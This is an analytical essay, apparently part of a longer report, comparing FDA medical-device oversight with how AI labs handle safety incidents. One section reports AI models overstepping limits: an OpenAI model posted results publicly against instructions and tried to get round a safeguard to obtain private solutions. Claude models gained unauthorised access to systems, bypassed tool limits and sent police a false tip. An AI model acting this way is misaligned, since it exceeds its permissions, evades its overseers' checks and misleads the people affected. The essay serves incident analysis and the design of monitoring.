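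Even basic categories such as "death" and "injury" can mislead. The only two deaths listed in the 943 reports were of DarioHealth users, and neither narrative indicates that the monitor was involved. In another report, labelled an injury, HeartFlow's heart-scan analysis gave a negative result for a patient who later needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow traced the mistake to an analyst rather than the software, so Babic and colleagues consider the label wrong. That seems too strict, since the FDA's reporting rule covers user error as well as faulty software, and the false reassurance was just as dangerous either way.

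Counting reports can also hide a serious fault. A remote patient monitoring system would rank among the safest devices by number of reports because it had only two, but both were about it failing to send emergency alerts to the right people. Neither patient was seriously harmed.

### Why slow decline goes unreported

The reporting rule covers individual events, and a gradual decline may not appear in any of them. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that assigns each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The prediction isn't clearly wrong for any one healthy patient, because one in five people with that score should be healthy. It is badly wrong for the group as a whole, which has 70 healthy patients instead of the implied 20, but nobody is required to report on the group.

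A model that never changes can still become less accurate in two ways. In covariate shift, the patients or measurements change, as when a ward starts to admit much older people. In concept drift, the same measurements come to mean something different. If doctors began giving every new patient a drug that lowers fever, a normal temperature would no longer be much evidence against sepsis. Neither change is an adverse event under the FDA's rule. Doctors who find a program has become useless may also just ignore it, leaving no complaint to investigate.

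Babic and colleagues suggest that makers send the FDA an update every quarter if they have changed the training data significantly or know that the conditions of use have changed. Makers could also check whether similar patients get very different results. This would make known problems visible, but a maker can't report a shift it hasn't noticed.

The FDA has moved towards asking makers to look for such shifts. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that a 2025 draft guidance said makers of AI devices should have a plan for monitoring performance after release. When the FDA asked how this monitoring should work, it received more than 100 comments, which MedTech Dive summarised. The trade group AdvaMed considered the existing quality rules sufficient and opposed new requirements for every AI device. The American Hospital Association wanted makers to do the monitoring, because many hospitals, especially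 rural ones, lack the staff.

Another trade group, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, argued that models which don't update themselves may need no monitoring after release. This argument is weak because a locked model can't adapt when its patients change. The hospitals have a better case, but makers can't measure sensitivity without hospital records of which patients turned out to be ill, so monitoring has to involve both makers and hospitals.

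### A separate alarm for the released version

In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) tried to turn monitoring into a set of rules that a manufacturer could run. Whenever new data arrive, their system retrains the model and marks the new version for approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. It also checks whether to raise an alarm about the version already in use.

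Judging the new version separately from the released one lets a maker see the most dangerous situation, in which the new version is rejected while there is an alarm on the released one. If there is no alarm, the maker can keep using the released version after a rejection. If there is one, the maker has no safe replacement and must consider restricting or withdrawing the product.

The researchers tested the system on public sepsis data from two hospitals. The table shows their eleven rounds of retraining.

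| Round | New data or other change | New version's sensitivity | Decision on the new version | Alarm on the released version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Patients from the first hospital | 72% to 75% | Approve | No |
| 6 | Patients from the second hospital | 80.9% | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Clean new data, but a training set contaminated with data from the other hospital | 70.2% | Clinical review | No |
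| 8 | 100 records with extreme distortions | 69.7% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Clean data | 82.4% | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | Reject | Yes |

In round 7, AEGIS sent the new version for review because its sensitivity was 2.1 percentage points below that of the original version, the fixed reference, and the rules allowed a loss of at most 1.5 points. The new version was still well above the minimum sensitivity of 65%.

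The decision in round 8 is harder to defend. AEGIS approved the new version even though it was slightly less sensitive than the one in round 7. The researchers' comparison shows that the same rules without the alarm would have sent it for review. They argue that the case for replacing a released version is stronger when that version is at risk, which may be right in an emergency. But the alarm then affects the release decision, so the two aren't fully independent, and a maker could replace a failing version with one it would normally have held back.

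The researchers designed rounds 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions, so these rounds show that the rules work as written but provide little evidence that AEGIS would detect a problem nobody had planned.

#### How many patients does it take to notice a change?

A more realistic test used the actual differences between the two hospitals. For each of 34 features, such as vital signs, AEGIS compares the distribution in a new batch of patients with that in a reference group. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, with a stricter threshold because it runs 34 tests at once, and combines the results into a drift score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.30 counts as minor drift.

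Afdideh and colleagues drew 100 batches of each size from each hospital. In the table, separation is the chance that a random batch from the second hospital scores higher than one from the first, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Patients per batch | Separation | Second-hospital batches flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 11% | 0% |
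| 500 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |

With 100 patients, the scores separated the two hospitals almost perfectly, but none reached the threshold of 0.30, which was too high for batches of that size. A ward that admits ten patients a day would take 50 days to collect the 500 that AEGIS needed. A lower threshold would give an earlier warning, probably with more false alarms. By the rule of three, even zero false alarms in 100 batches is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3%.

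The drift score also never reached 0.90, the level reserved for extreme shifts, so moving the program to another hospital would not have set off the alarm through drift alone.

The score covers only covariate shift and examines one feature at a time, so it can miss a change in how features relate to each other. AEGIS can catch some concept drift indirectly when performance falls, but only if experts have labelled recent cases correctly. The sepsis model used data from each patient's whole stay in intensive care, which a real early warning system wouldn't have. Afdideh and colleagues call their thresholds illustrative and have not tested the system in a working hospital.

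In a second trial, on software that outlines brain tumours, each new version had to score at least as well as the last one released, with no margin. The version from round 7 scored 0.742 on a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with an expert's outline. AEGIS then rejected five versions in a row, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723. Some of that decline may be real, but under this rule one lucky high score can also block equally good versions.

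### OpenAI's long-running model

No law sets out a full procedure for AI labs like the one that takes medical software makers from complaint to recall. Two accounts from 2026 cover many of the same steps, and the questions a CAPA inspector would ask apply to both: did the company find the cause, did it show that the fix worked, and whom did it tell and when?

In July 2026 OpenAI described the model discussed earlier, which it had paused after staff saw unwanted behaviour in internal use. In one incident, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only in an internal channel, but the model posted them on the public site of a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several contestants had already used the method in their own entries, so pausing the model could only prevent further leaks.

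In another incident the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was working on.

OpenAI found that one likely cause was its models becoming worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the new model to remember them better. Forgetting doesn't explain everything, though. The contest's instructions told entrants to post publicly, so the model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. In the incident with the private solutions, the model wrote that it was trying to get round a safeguard, which suggests it hadn't forgotten the safeguard. The monitor OpenAI added can pause a session when it detects such behaviour, whatever the cause.

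OpenAI's main evidence that the fix works comes from replaying earlier situations. The company notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same misbehaviour, so an uneventful replay may not have tested the safeguards.

In one case, the safeguards missed a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine. OpenAI rated the action low in severity. The command timed out before it ran. The FDA's rule for malfunctions requires a manufacturer to consider what would happen if the fault occurred again. By that standard, the timeout does not justify a lower rating, although the worst result here might only have been lost work.

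OpenAI also reports no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. The post doesn't give the number of sessions the model ran, which a reader would need to judge that result. OpenAI was still adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often. Each adjustment changes a safety control, so the company should repeat the replay every time.

The account became public on 20 July, weeks after limited access had resumed. It doesn't date the incidents or mention notifying the contest's organisers. The lab published it voluntarily, and it gives other labs specific failures to test for. A device maker's corrective and preventive action (CAPA) file would contain more detail, but outsiders would rarely see it.

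### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On a page about an unsolved murder, it used the form to send the police an invented tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description.

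The tip did little damage. It was marked as spam and never forwarded, and the police found it in the site's records after Anthropic told them about it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police objected to how long Anthropic had taken to tell them. The table compares Anthropic's response to the tip with its response to earlier and more serious incidents.

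| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth case, which its first search had missed |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the tip |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026); Anthropic gives 8 October |
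| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report |

#### Why it took 72 days to find

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first search of its records covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some in which a model had internet access. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while assembling transcripts for the evaluator METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious as the four break-ins.

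Anthropic discovered the tip nineteen days after it reported this result. A search for break-ins can easily miss a model filling in a public form. To find the tip, somebody first had to recognize false statements to public bodies as a hazard. A risk file for agents that browse the web could have listed this hazard in advance, since almost any website has a form.

Complaints couldn't have helped, because the model left the name and contact fields empty and the police had no way to know that an AI had written the tip, let alone whose AI it was. Strangers affected by an agent's actions often won't know whom to tell, so the lab has to check outgoing actions itself, preferably before they take effect.

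#### The cause and the fix

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and other unintended actions. Claude models also ran commands on an outside server, reached restricted data and got around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

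Persistence doesn't seem to explain the tip, because the model met no obstacle. Its instructions banned logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't ban submitting forms. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic believes Claude was only producing example content for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though the company says its view may change. On that reading, the main cause was a test that let a model carry out invented tasks on real websites.

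Anthropic removed that cause by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is the kind of risk control that ISO 14971 ranks highest, because the model can't send a false tip from a test with no connection. The drawback is that some abilities are hard to test offline.

There is less evidence for the other measures. Anthropic built new tooling and reports that it blocked all the described cases in tests. This check is necessary, but the company already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence that the tool would block new kinds of mistakes. A stronger test would use incidents that the tool's builders had never seen and count how often the tool blocks harmless actions. Anthropic is also changing its training, but accepts that training alone isn't enough in the short term.

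Such measures can be narrow. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier fix, a classifier that blocks a model when it tries to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The police tip came from a test that used the web on purpose, so this classifier probably would not have blocked it.

#### Who was told, and when?

Anthropic notified the police nine days after it discovered the tip, and it also informed the White House and every agency involved in the other cases. The Philadelphia police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". But a device maker that did the same would have met the FDA's 30-day deadline, which runs from when the maker learns of the event. Of the 81 days between the tip and the notice, 72 passed before Anthropic found the tip, so a shorter reporting deadline would have made almost no difference.

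Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four break-ins independently. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. CAPA doesn't require anything like this, since a device maker normally investigates its own failures and an inspector reads the file later. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the October disclosures but said they underlined the need for independent checks. His point is sound because Anthropic both chose what to search for and decided how serious each result was.

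### When must a lab report an incident?

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of September 21, 2025* (2025). New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice gives specific deadlines.

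| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline after it learns of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device reporting | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recur | 30 calendar days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours |
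| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |

The AI laws set shorter deadlines than the FDA usually does, but SB 53 covers far fewer events. The critical safety incidents it covers include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after a developer loses control of a model or someone gains unauthorised access to its weights. A model deceiving its developer to escape control also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

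The false police tip almost certainly falls outside that definition. OpenAI's incidents probably do as well, though a lawyer could argue that the definition covers the model that tried to bypass a safeguard. Both companies published their accounts without a clear legal duty, so another lab with the same failures could have chosen not to disclose them.

Device law is much broader because it includes malfunctions that haven't yet hurt anyone. These made up 91% of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues studied, so the FDA would have received just 86 of them if it had required reports only after an injury or death. A broad duty also brings in poor reports, and many in the FDA's database are incomplete or mislabelled. But near misses can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, and a law that covers only deaths and catastrophes gives up those warnings.

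The EU code comes closest to CAPA. Signatories must analyse the root cause of an incident, send further reports while they deal with it, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. SB 53 requires a short description of the incident, so a developer could comply without showing that its fix worked.

Regulators can also demand records after an incident. In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

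The FTC's demands could reveal more than a voluntary report because the company doesn't choose what to include. But the FTC is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, whereas the FDA can inspect a device maker without suspecting a violation. The FDA also specifies which records of complaints and of corrective and preventive actions device makers must keep. No federal law requires AI labs to keep such records, so the FTC can only ask for whatever the companies happened to write down.

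## Building a medical device on a general-purpose model

A company that builds a medical device on a general-purpose model has to keep device records for software that another company developed without keeping such records. It must show that its product is safe for one stated use, while the lab may change the model for reasons unrelated to medicine. The company avoids this problem if its product doesn't legally count as a device.

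### When is a health chatbot a device?

Under US law, software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016, Congress excluded some functions, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with disease. It also excluded software that makes recommendations to health professionals, if they can review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. This second exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients.

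In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions. It had generally treated software as a device if it gave a doctor only one recommendation. It now says it won't enforce device requirements against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA still considers whether the software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it. The FDA also lets more products that estimate measures such as blood pressure count as wellness products, if their makers don't offer them for medical purposes. An attorney told MedTech Dive that the agency hasn't changed how it regulates AI software that does count as a device.

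| Function | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Suggests a bedtime routine to someone who wants to sleep better | Wellness product, not a device |
| Lists treatment options for a doctor, with the guideline behind each one | Decision support, not a device |
| Tells people with diabetes how to change their insulin dose | Device |
| Answers the same insulin question in a general chatbot | Disputed |

ChatGPT Health belongs in the last row. OpenAI launched it in January 2026 as a separate part of ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and fitness apps. The company said it could help users understand test results and prepare for appointments, but wasn't for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA has not authorized it, and MedTech Dive describes commercial chatbots in general as outside the agency's current purview.

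The FDA's current practice doesn't settle the law. When the FDA determines a product's intended use, it can consider the product's design and advertising as well as any disclaimer. Congress excluded software that displays laboratory results from the definition of a medical device, but not software intended to interpret them, and explaining a cholesterol result to a user comes close to interpretation.

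The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI doesn't explain which generative AI functions are devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. That would mean giving up intended use as the test for whether software is a device, which would probably take a new law.

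### Has the FDA authorized a generative AI device?

By September 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive. The FDA still seems to have authorized no generative AI devices by early December. It has given a few generative tools "breakthrough" status, which gives their makers more contact with its reviewers but no permission to sell them.

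On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* reports that its maker calls it the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models. Patients talk to a language model, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan their doctor has set.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. The health department's statement and the company's can both be true if the department counts only devices in which generative AI performs the medical function. If so, the clearance is little evidence of how the FDA would judge a model that chose the dose itself.

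In UpDoc, as in the safer version of the imaginary dosing chatbot, an ordinary program does the arithmetic. The remaining danger is in the conversation. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the model records a blood glucose of 150, the program will calculate correctly from the wrong number. UpDoc limits how much the dose can change at once. If the patient reports a symptom that the doctor's plan doesn't cover, it locks and sends the patient for medical help.

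The FDA's summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". Its evidence is software documentation and studies in which patients and clinicians carried out critical tasks with the app. The summary gives no error rate for the conversation, so an outsider can't tell how often the app records a spoken number wrongly.

UpDoc also has a PCCP that covers six categories of change, such as new languages and new sources of glucose readings. Every change must leave the fixed dosing logic in place and pass all its tests. No category covers replacing the language model, so the ordinary 510(k) rule on significant changes will apply if UpDoc does so, according to the clearance letter (FDA, 2025).

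Many other companies avoid such questions. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by sticking to tasks such as administration.

### Software of unknown provenance

Device makers have long used software they didn't write, such as operating systems and databases. IEC 62304 calls some of it "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers generally available software that wasn't developed for use in a medical device, and older software without adequate development records. A general-purpose model fits the first description.

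The standard requires the maker to control how it uses the software and to plan for the software's failure, but not to reconstruct how others developed it. The table shows the main duties for software in the higher safety classes, with invented examples.

| The maker must | With a database program | With a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the product, its manufacturer and the exact version | Record the version number | Record a dated model name, although the lab may change the filters around it |
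| Specify what the software must do in the device | "Return a patient's record within one second" | "Extract the child's weight and its unit correctly from at least 99.9% of messages" |
| Check published lists of known faults for danger to patients | Read the supplier's bug list | Read the system card, which reports test results but doesn't list every known fault |
| Consider how its failure could cause harm | A missing record | A wrong answer, an invented one or a refusal |
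| Plan for updates and for the end of support | Keep the old version until the new one passes | Test a replacement before the lab retires the old model |

These duties assume that a maker can keep using the version it tested. A maker can do this with a database program because it has its own copy, but a maker that uses a model through an API depends on the lab to keep the model running.

The model's developer also makes choices that affect safety. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists refusals, content policies, the format of answers and version control among them, and notes that the device maker may have little access to information about the model. If a lab tightened its self-harm filter, for example, a program for poison-centre nurses might stop answering questions about overdoses, and the device would no longer work even though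 its maker had changed nothing.

A maker can reduce this dependence by contract. ISO 13485 requires purchasing agreements, where applicable, to make the supplier give notice before any change that affects whether its product still meets the buyer's requirements. A small company may struggle to get such a promise from a large lab. The maker can instead run an open-weight model on its own computers. Nobody can then change or retire the model without the maker's agreement, but the maker may still not know what data the model was trained on and has to fix any newly discovered weakness itself.

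#### Detecting a change

A maker can also test for unannounced changes. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the device consultancy Innolitics, describes a method the firm proposed to the FDA in 2024, in which the maker repeats a performance test every night.

This should catch large changes, such as the refusals in the poison-centre example, but it is much less effective for rare errors. If a chatbot gives a dangerous dose in 1 of 100,000 answers, a nightly test of 1,000 new questions will find one such answer about every hundred nights. If an update makes the error ten times as common, the test will find one every ten nights on average, and the maker may take weeks to notice the increase.

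### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA asked for comments on these problems in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026. The paper is neither guidance nor policy. It doesn't communicate what evidence the FDA expects in future submissions, according to the agency, and it doesn't address whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

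Binding expectations may be far off. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, with important guidance following years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions, including the first PCCPs. A company preparing a generative device now may learn more from the next few authorizations than from the paper.

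#### Placing a function on the two axes

Innolitics gives several of the FDA's examples of how software functions would rank on two axes, independence and the consequences of a wrong output. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low on both. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision ranks lower on consequences than independently ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

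The FDA grades how directive an answer is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the grade. The agency is also considering higher grades for software that patients use, because they may be less able to spot a mistake. It would look at whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general facts about a drug can end with advice to stop taking it.

Too much caution is also an error. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about chest pain and 20 of them are having a heart attack. A chatbot that sends everyone to an emergency department catches all 20, but it also sends 980 people who may not need to go. It would get a perfect score on a test that measured only missed emergencies.

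#### An exam for software

A generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, so the FDA draws on how doctors are trained and assessed, since they aren't tested on every case they might meet either. Under its "competency-based" approach, a device would first go through benchmarking, or standard tests outside patient care. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups. The examples for the dosing chatbot are invented.

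| Group | What the tests would cover | Example for the dosing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (3 elements) | Recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, admitting uncertainty | It sends a parent for urgent help when a child has swallowed a whole bottle |
| Clinical proficiency (4) | Knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | It asks whether "22" means pounds or kilograms |
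| Generalizability (2) | Consistency when someone repeats or rephrases a question; performance across groups of users | It gives the same dose to parents who write in different dialects |
| Agentic conduct (1) | Planning, noticing tool errors, asking a person before irreversible steps | It asks before ordering a medicine |

The device maker would have to test the product as users will receive it. The underlying model's high score on a medical exam would not be enough, because the maker's instructions, data sources and filters can all change the model's answers.

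The maker would also set its methods and acceptance criteria in advance. The experts who grade the answers should be independent of both the maker and the model's developer, and the FDA would apply the same condition to a language model used as a grader. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation wouldn't meet that condition, because one OpenAI model grades another.

Another weakness of public benchmarks, which the FDA acknowledges, is that a model may have been trained on the questions. A device maker can't easily rule this out, since it usually doesn't know what data the lab used. Privately held tests would help. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering whether independent third parties could maintain them.

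The comparison with doctors has limits. An examiner can assume that a doctor who handles difficult cases will also manage simple ones, but a language model may still fail them. Doctors also make different mistakes from one another, so a colleague may notice if one of them confuses two drugs, but a fault in a model can recur in every hospital that uses it.

#### Confirmation in clinical settings

After benchmarking, the maker would confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The FDA describes five approaches, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure:

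1. Running the device on stored data from real patients.
2. "Shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a working clinic but staff don't see its outputs.
3. Conversations with actors trained to play patients.
4. Having clinicians judge the device's answers in real cases.
5. A prospective clinical study.

The first two can't show how people respond to an output. The imaginary sepsis program would have done well in shadow deployment because it failed only when nurses didn't act on its alerts. The FDA says a prospective study might not be necessary in every case, so a reviewer should ask whether the chosen approach could have revealed the most serious failure listed in the risk file.

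Many questions have no single correct answer. For these, the FDA suggests comparing the device's answers with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. These are very different standards, because a device that only matched the median clinician would do worse than about half of clinicians. That could still be good for patients who would otherwise see nobody, but much less so for patients in a specialist hospital.

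Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, and doubts that new names will help. She is largely right, but a maker can still use the list of ten elements to look for missing requirements in its traceability matrix.

### Less evidence before sale, more after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, watch for drift, and have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations. The labs make a similar argument for iterative deployment, but for a medical device a regulator would set the terms.

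Innolitics strongly supports the idea, arguing that a study before sale covers one version at one time and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring continues as the device and its patients change. Innolitics sells services to such companies, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it is right that some failures appear only in use. Lenz is more sceptical that the FDA will follow through, because the agency has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but, in her experience, has been reluctant to accept one.

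The trade also exposes patients to risks that a longer test might have found. The number of patients exposed depends on the amount of monitoring. Suppose a maker tests 3,000 answers before sale and finds no harmful ones. By the rule of three, the true rate of harmful answers could still be about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a device that gives 50,000 answers a month will give about 50 harmful ones. The table shows how long clinicians would take to find the first harmful answer if they reviewed a random sample each month and recognised every harmful answer in it.

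| Answers reviewed each month | Chance of finding a harmful one in a month | Average harmful answers before the first discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | About 275 |
| 1,000 | 63% | About 80 |
| 3,000 | 95% | About 53 |

A promise to monitor the device is too vague to replace premarket evidence. The maker would have to specify the sample size, who reviews the data and what result would restrict or stop sales, and the FDA would have to agree to these terms before the first sale. Even then, monitoring would be an acceptable substitute only for harms that patients can recover from, which may include a wrong dose of skin cream but not a missed stroke.

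The FDA also asks who should do the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but that in her experience this is "not always happening".

### Confidential files from model developers

The FDA suggests a "Foundation Model Device Master File" to give reviewers more information about the underlying model. A lab could voluntarily send the agency confidential information, and device makers could, with the lab's permission, refer to it in their submissions. One lawyer compared this to drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA how it makes the capsule without telling the drug company.

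According to Innolitics, the FDA would like such a file to cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, benchmark results for different groups of people, and the lab's commitments to announce updates. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the device maker would still have to show independently that its device is safe and effective.

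A master file would help the FDA more than the device maker. The maker can cite the file without seeing its contents, so it could use the lab's list of healthcare failures to improve its own risk file only if the lab shared that list separately. The lab's commitments about updates would also be more useful in a contract, which the maker could enforce.

The FDA acknowledges that labs have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are a small part of a large lab's business, and a detailed file on a model could reveal trade secrets or create expectations the lab would have to meet. Device makers could create an incentive by choosing models that come with such a file. That would work best if several models were good enough for the job.

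### What the comments ask for

The FDA received more than 500 comments by the time of RAPS's *GenAI*, a report by a society for regulatory professionals. Patients, healthcare providers and device companies all took part, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

Provider groups argue that technology companies, not doctors, should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (reported in Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is reasonable for faults that doctors can't see. But "technology company" can mean the device maker or the lab that built the model. The FDA's approach holds the device maker responsible, even for faults in a model that the device maker can't inspect.

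The AMA, the largest US doctors' association, has called for risk-based oversight. Business groups also accept that principle but disagree about how the FDA should apply it.

The most detailed business position is in U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber drew on feedback from developers of general-purpose models as well as device makers and health systems, so its comment gives some indication of what AI labs want. It supports the two axes but makes several objections:

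- The FDA hasn't given clear criteria for when information becomes "action-directing", so two makers could grade similar devices differently.
- Sharp boundaries between grades would encourage makers to design around the boundaries and not around the risks.
- The grades shouldn't become a new classification system that decides which route to market a device must take.
- Software for patients shouldn't automatically count as riskier. Information to discuss at a later appointment is less dangerous than advice to change a medicine immediately.
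- The FDA should test specific tasks under the intended use, because a general "competency" score might suggest humanlike ability.

The objection about competency is the strongest. A good average across ten elements could hide a dangerous weakness in unit conversion, the skill a parent asking about a dose depends on. The Chamber's argument about patients is only partly convincing, because a frightened patient may act that night on answers the company meant for discussion at the next appointment. The company should have to show that patients wait for the appointment before acting.

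Some of the disagreement predates the paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports on an earlier round of comments, in which the device industry group AdvaMed argued that the FDA already had enough power over generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

### Two releases in stages

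While the FDA considers the comments, two government pilots already let AI products reach patients in stages.

#### Prescribing acne treatment in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how supervision loosens.

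| Patients | What a doctor does | What a clean record would show about serious errors, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | Fewer than about 1 in 33 |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions after the AI has made them | Fewer than about 1 in 167, counting all 500 patients |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The figures in the last column follow from the rule of three. They are weak, but the narrow choice of treatments limits the harm from each mistake, and in the first stage a doctor can stop an error before it reaches the patient. The second stage can reveal an error only after the AI has decided, so the move from 100 to 101 patients matters most.

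A sound plan would set an acceptance criterion as well as a patient count, stating how many errors would keep the pilot in its first stage or send it back there. Doctors should record how often they change a prescription, since a doctor who has approved 60 good ones in a row may read the next one less carefully.

Even so, this plan is more definite than most staged releases by AI labs. It fixed the stages in advance, while OpenAI expanded its sycophantic GPT-4o update to all users in about two days. Utah can relax its own rules on prescribing, but it can't exempt a product from federal device law.

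#### Devices without prior authorization

The federal pilot, TEMPO, does relax device requirements. According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency may choose not to enforce the requirement for marketing authorization while a company offers its device through ACCESS, a Medicare payment programme for chronic conditions. The FDA expects to select up to about ten US manufacturers in each of four areas, including diabetes and heart risk, chronic pain, and depression or anxiety. The pilot excludes devices that could pose a serious risk to patients.

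The FDA asks prospective participants for evidence that the device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help. It also asks for performance goals, a plan for analysing the results and a schedule of interim reports, for example every six months. The company should later use its data to apply for authorization. In the meantime, the company can't sell the device for the same purpose outside the programme.

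Dexcom became the first participant in the FDA's TEMPO pilot in July 2026. It had treated its 2024 AI feature as wellness advice, but its TEMPO product is meant partly to help screen people for diabetes, which is clearly a medical use (FDA, *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, 2026). The FDA says it hasn't yet evaluated how effective the pilot's devices are for these uses.

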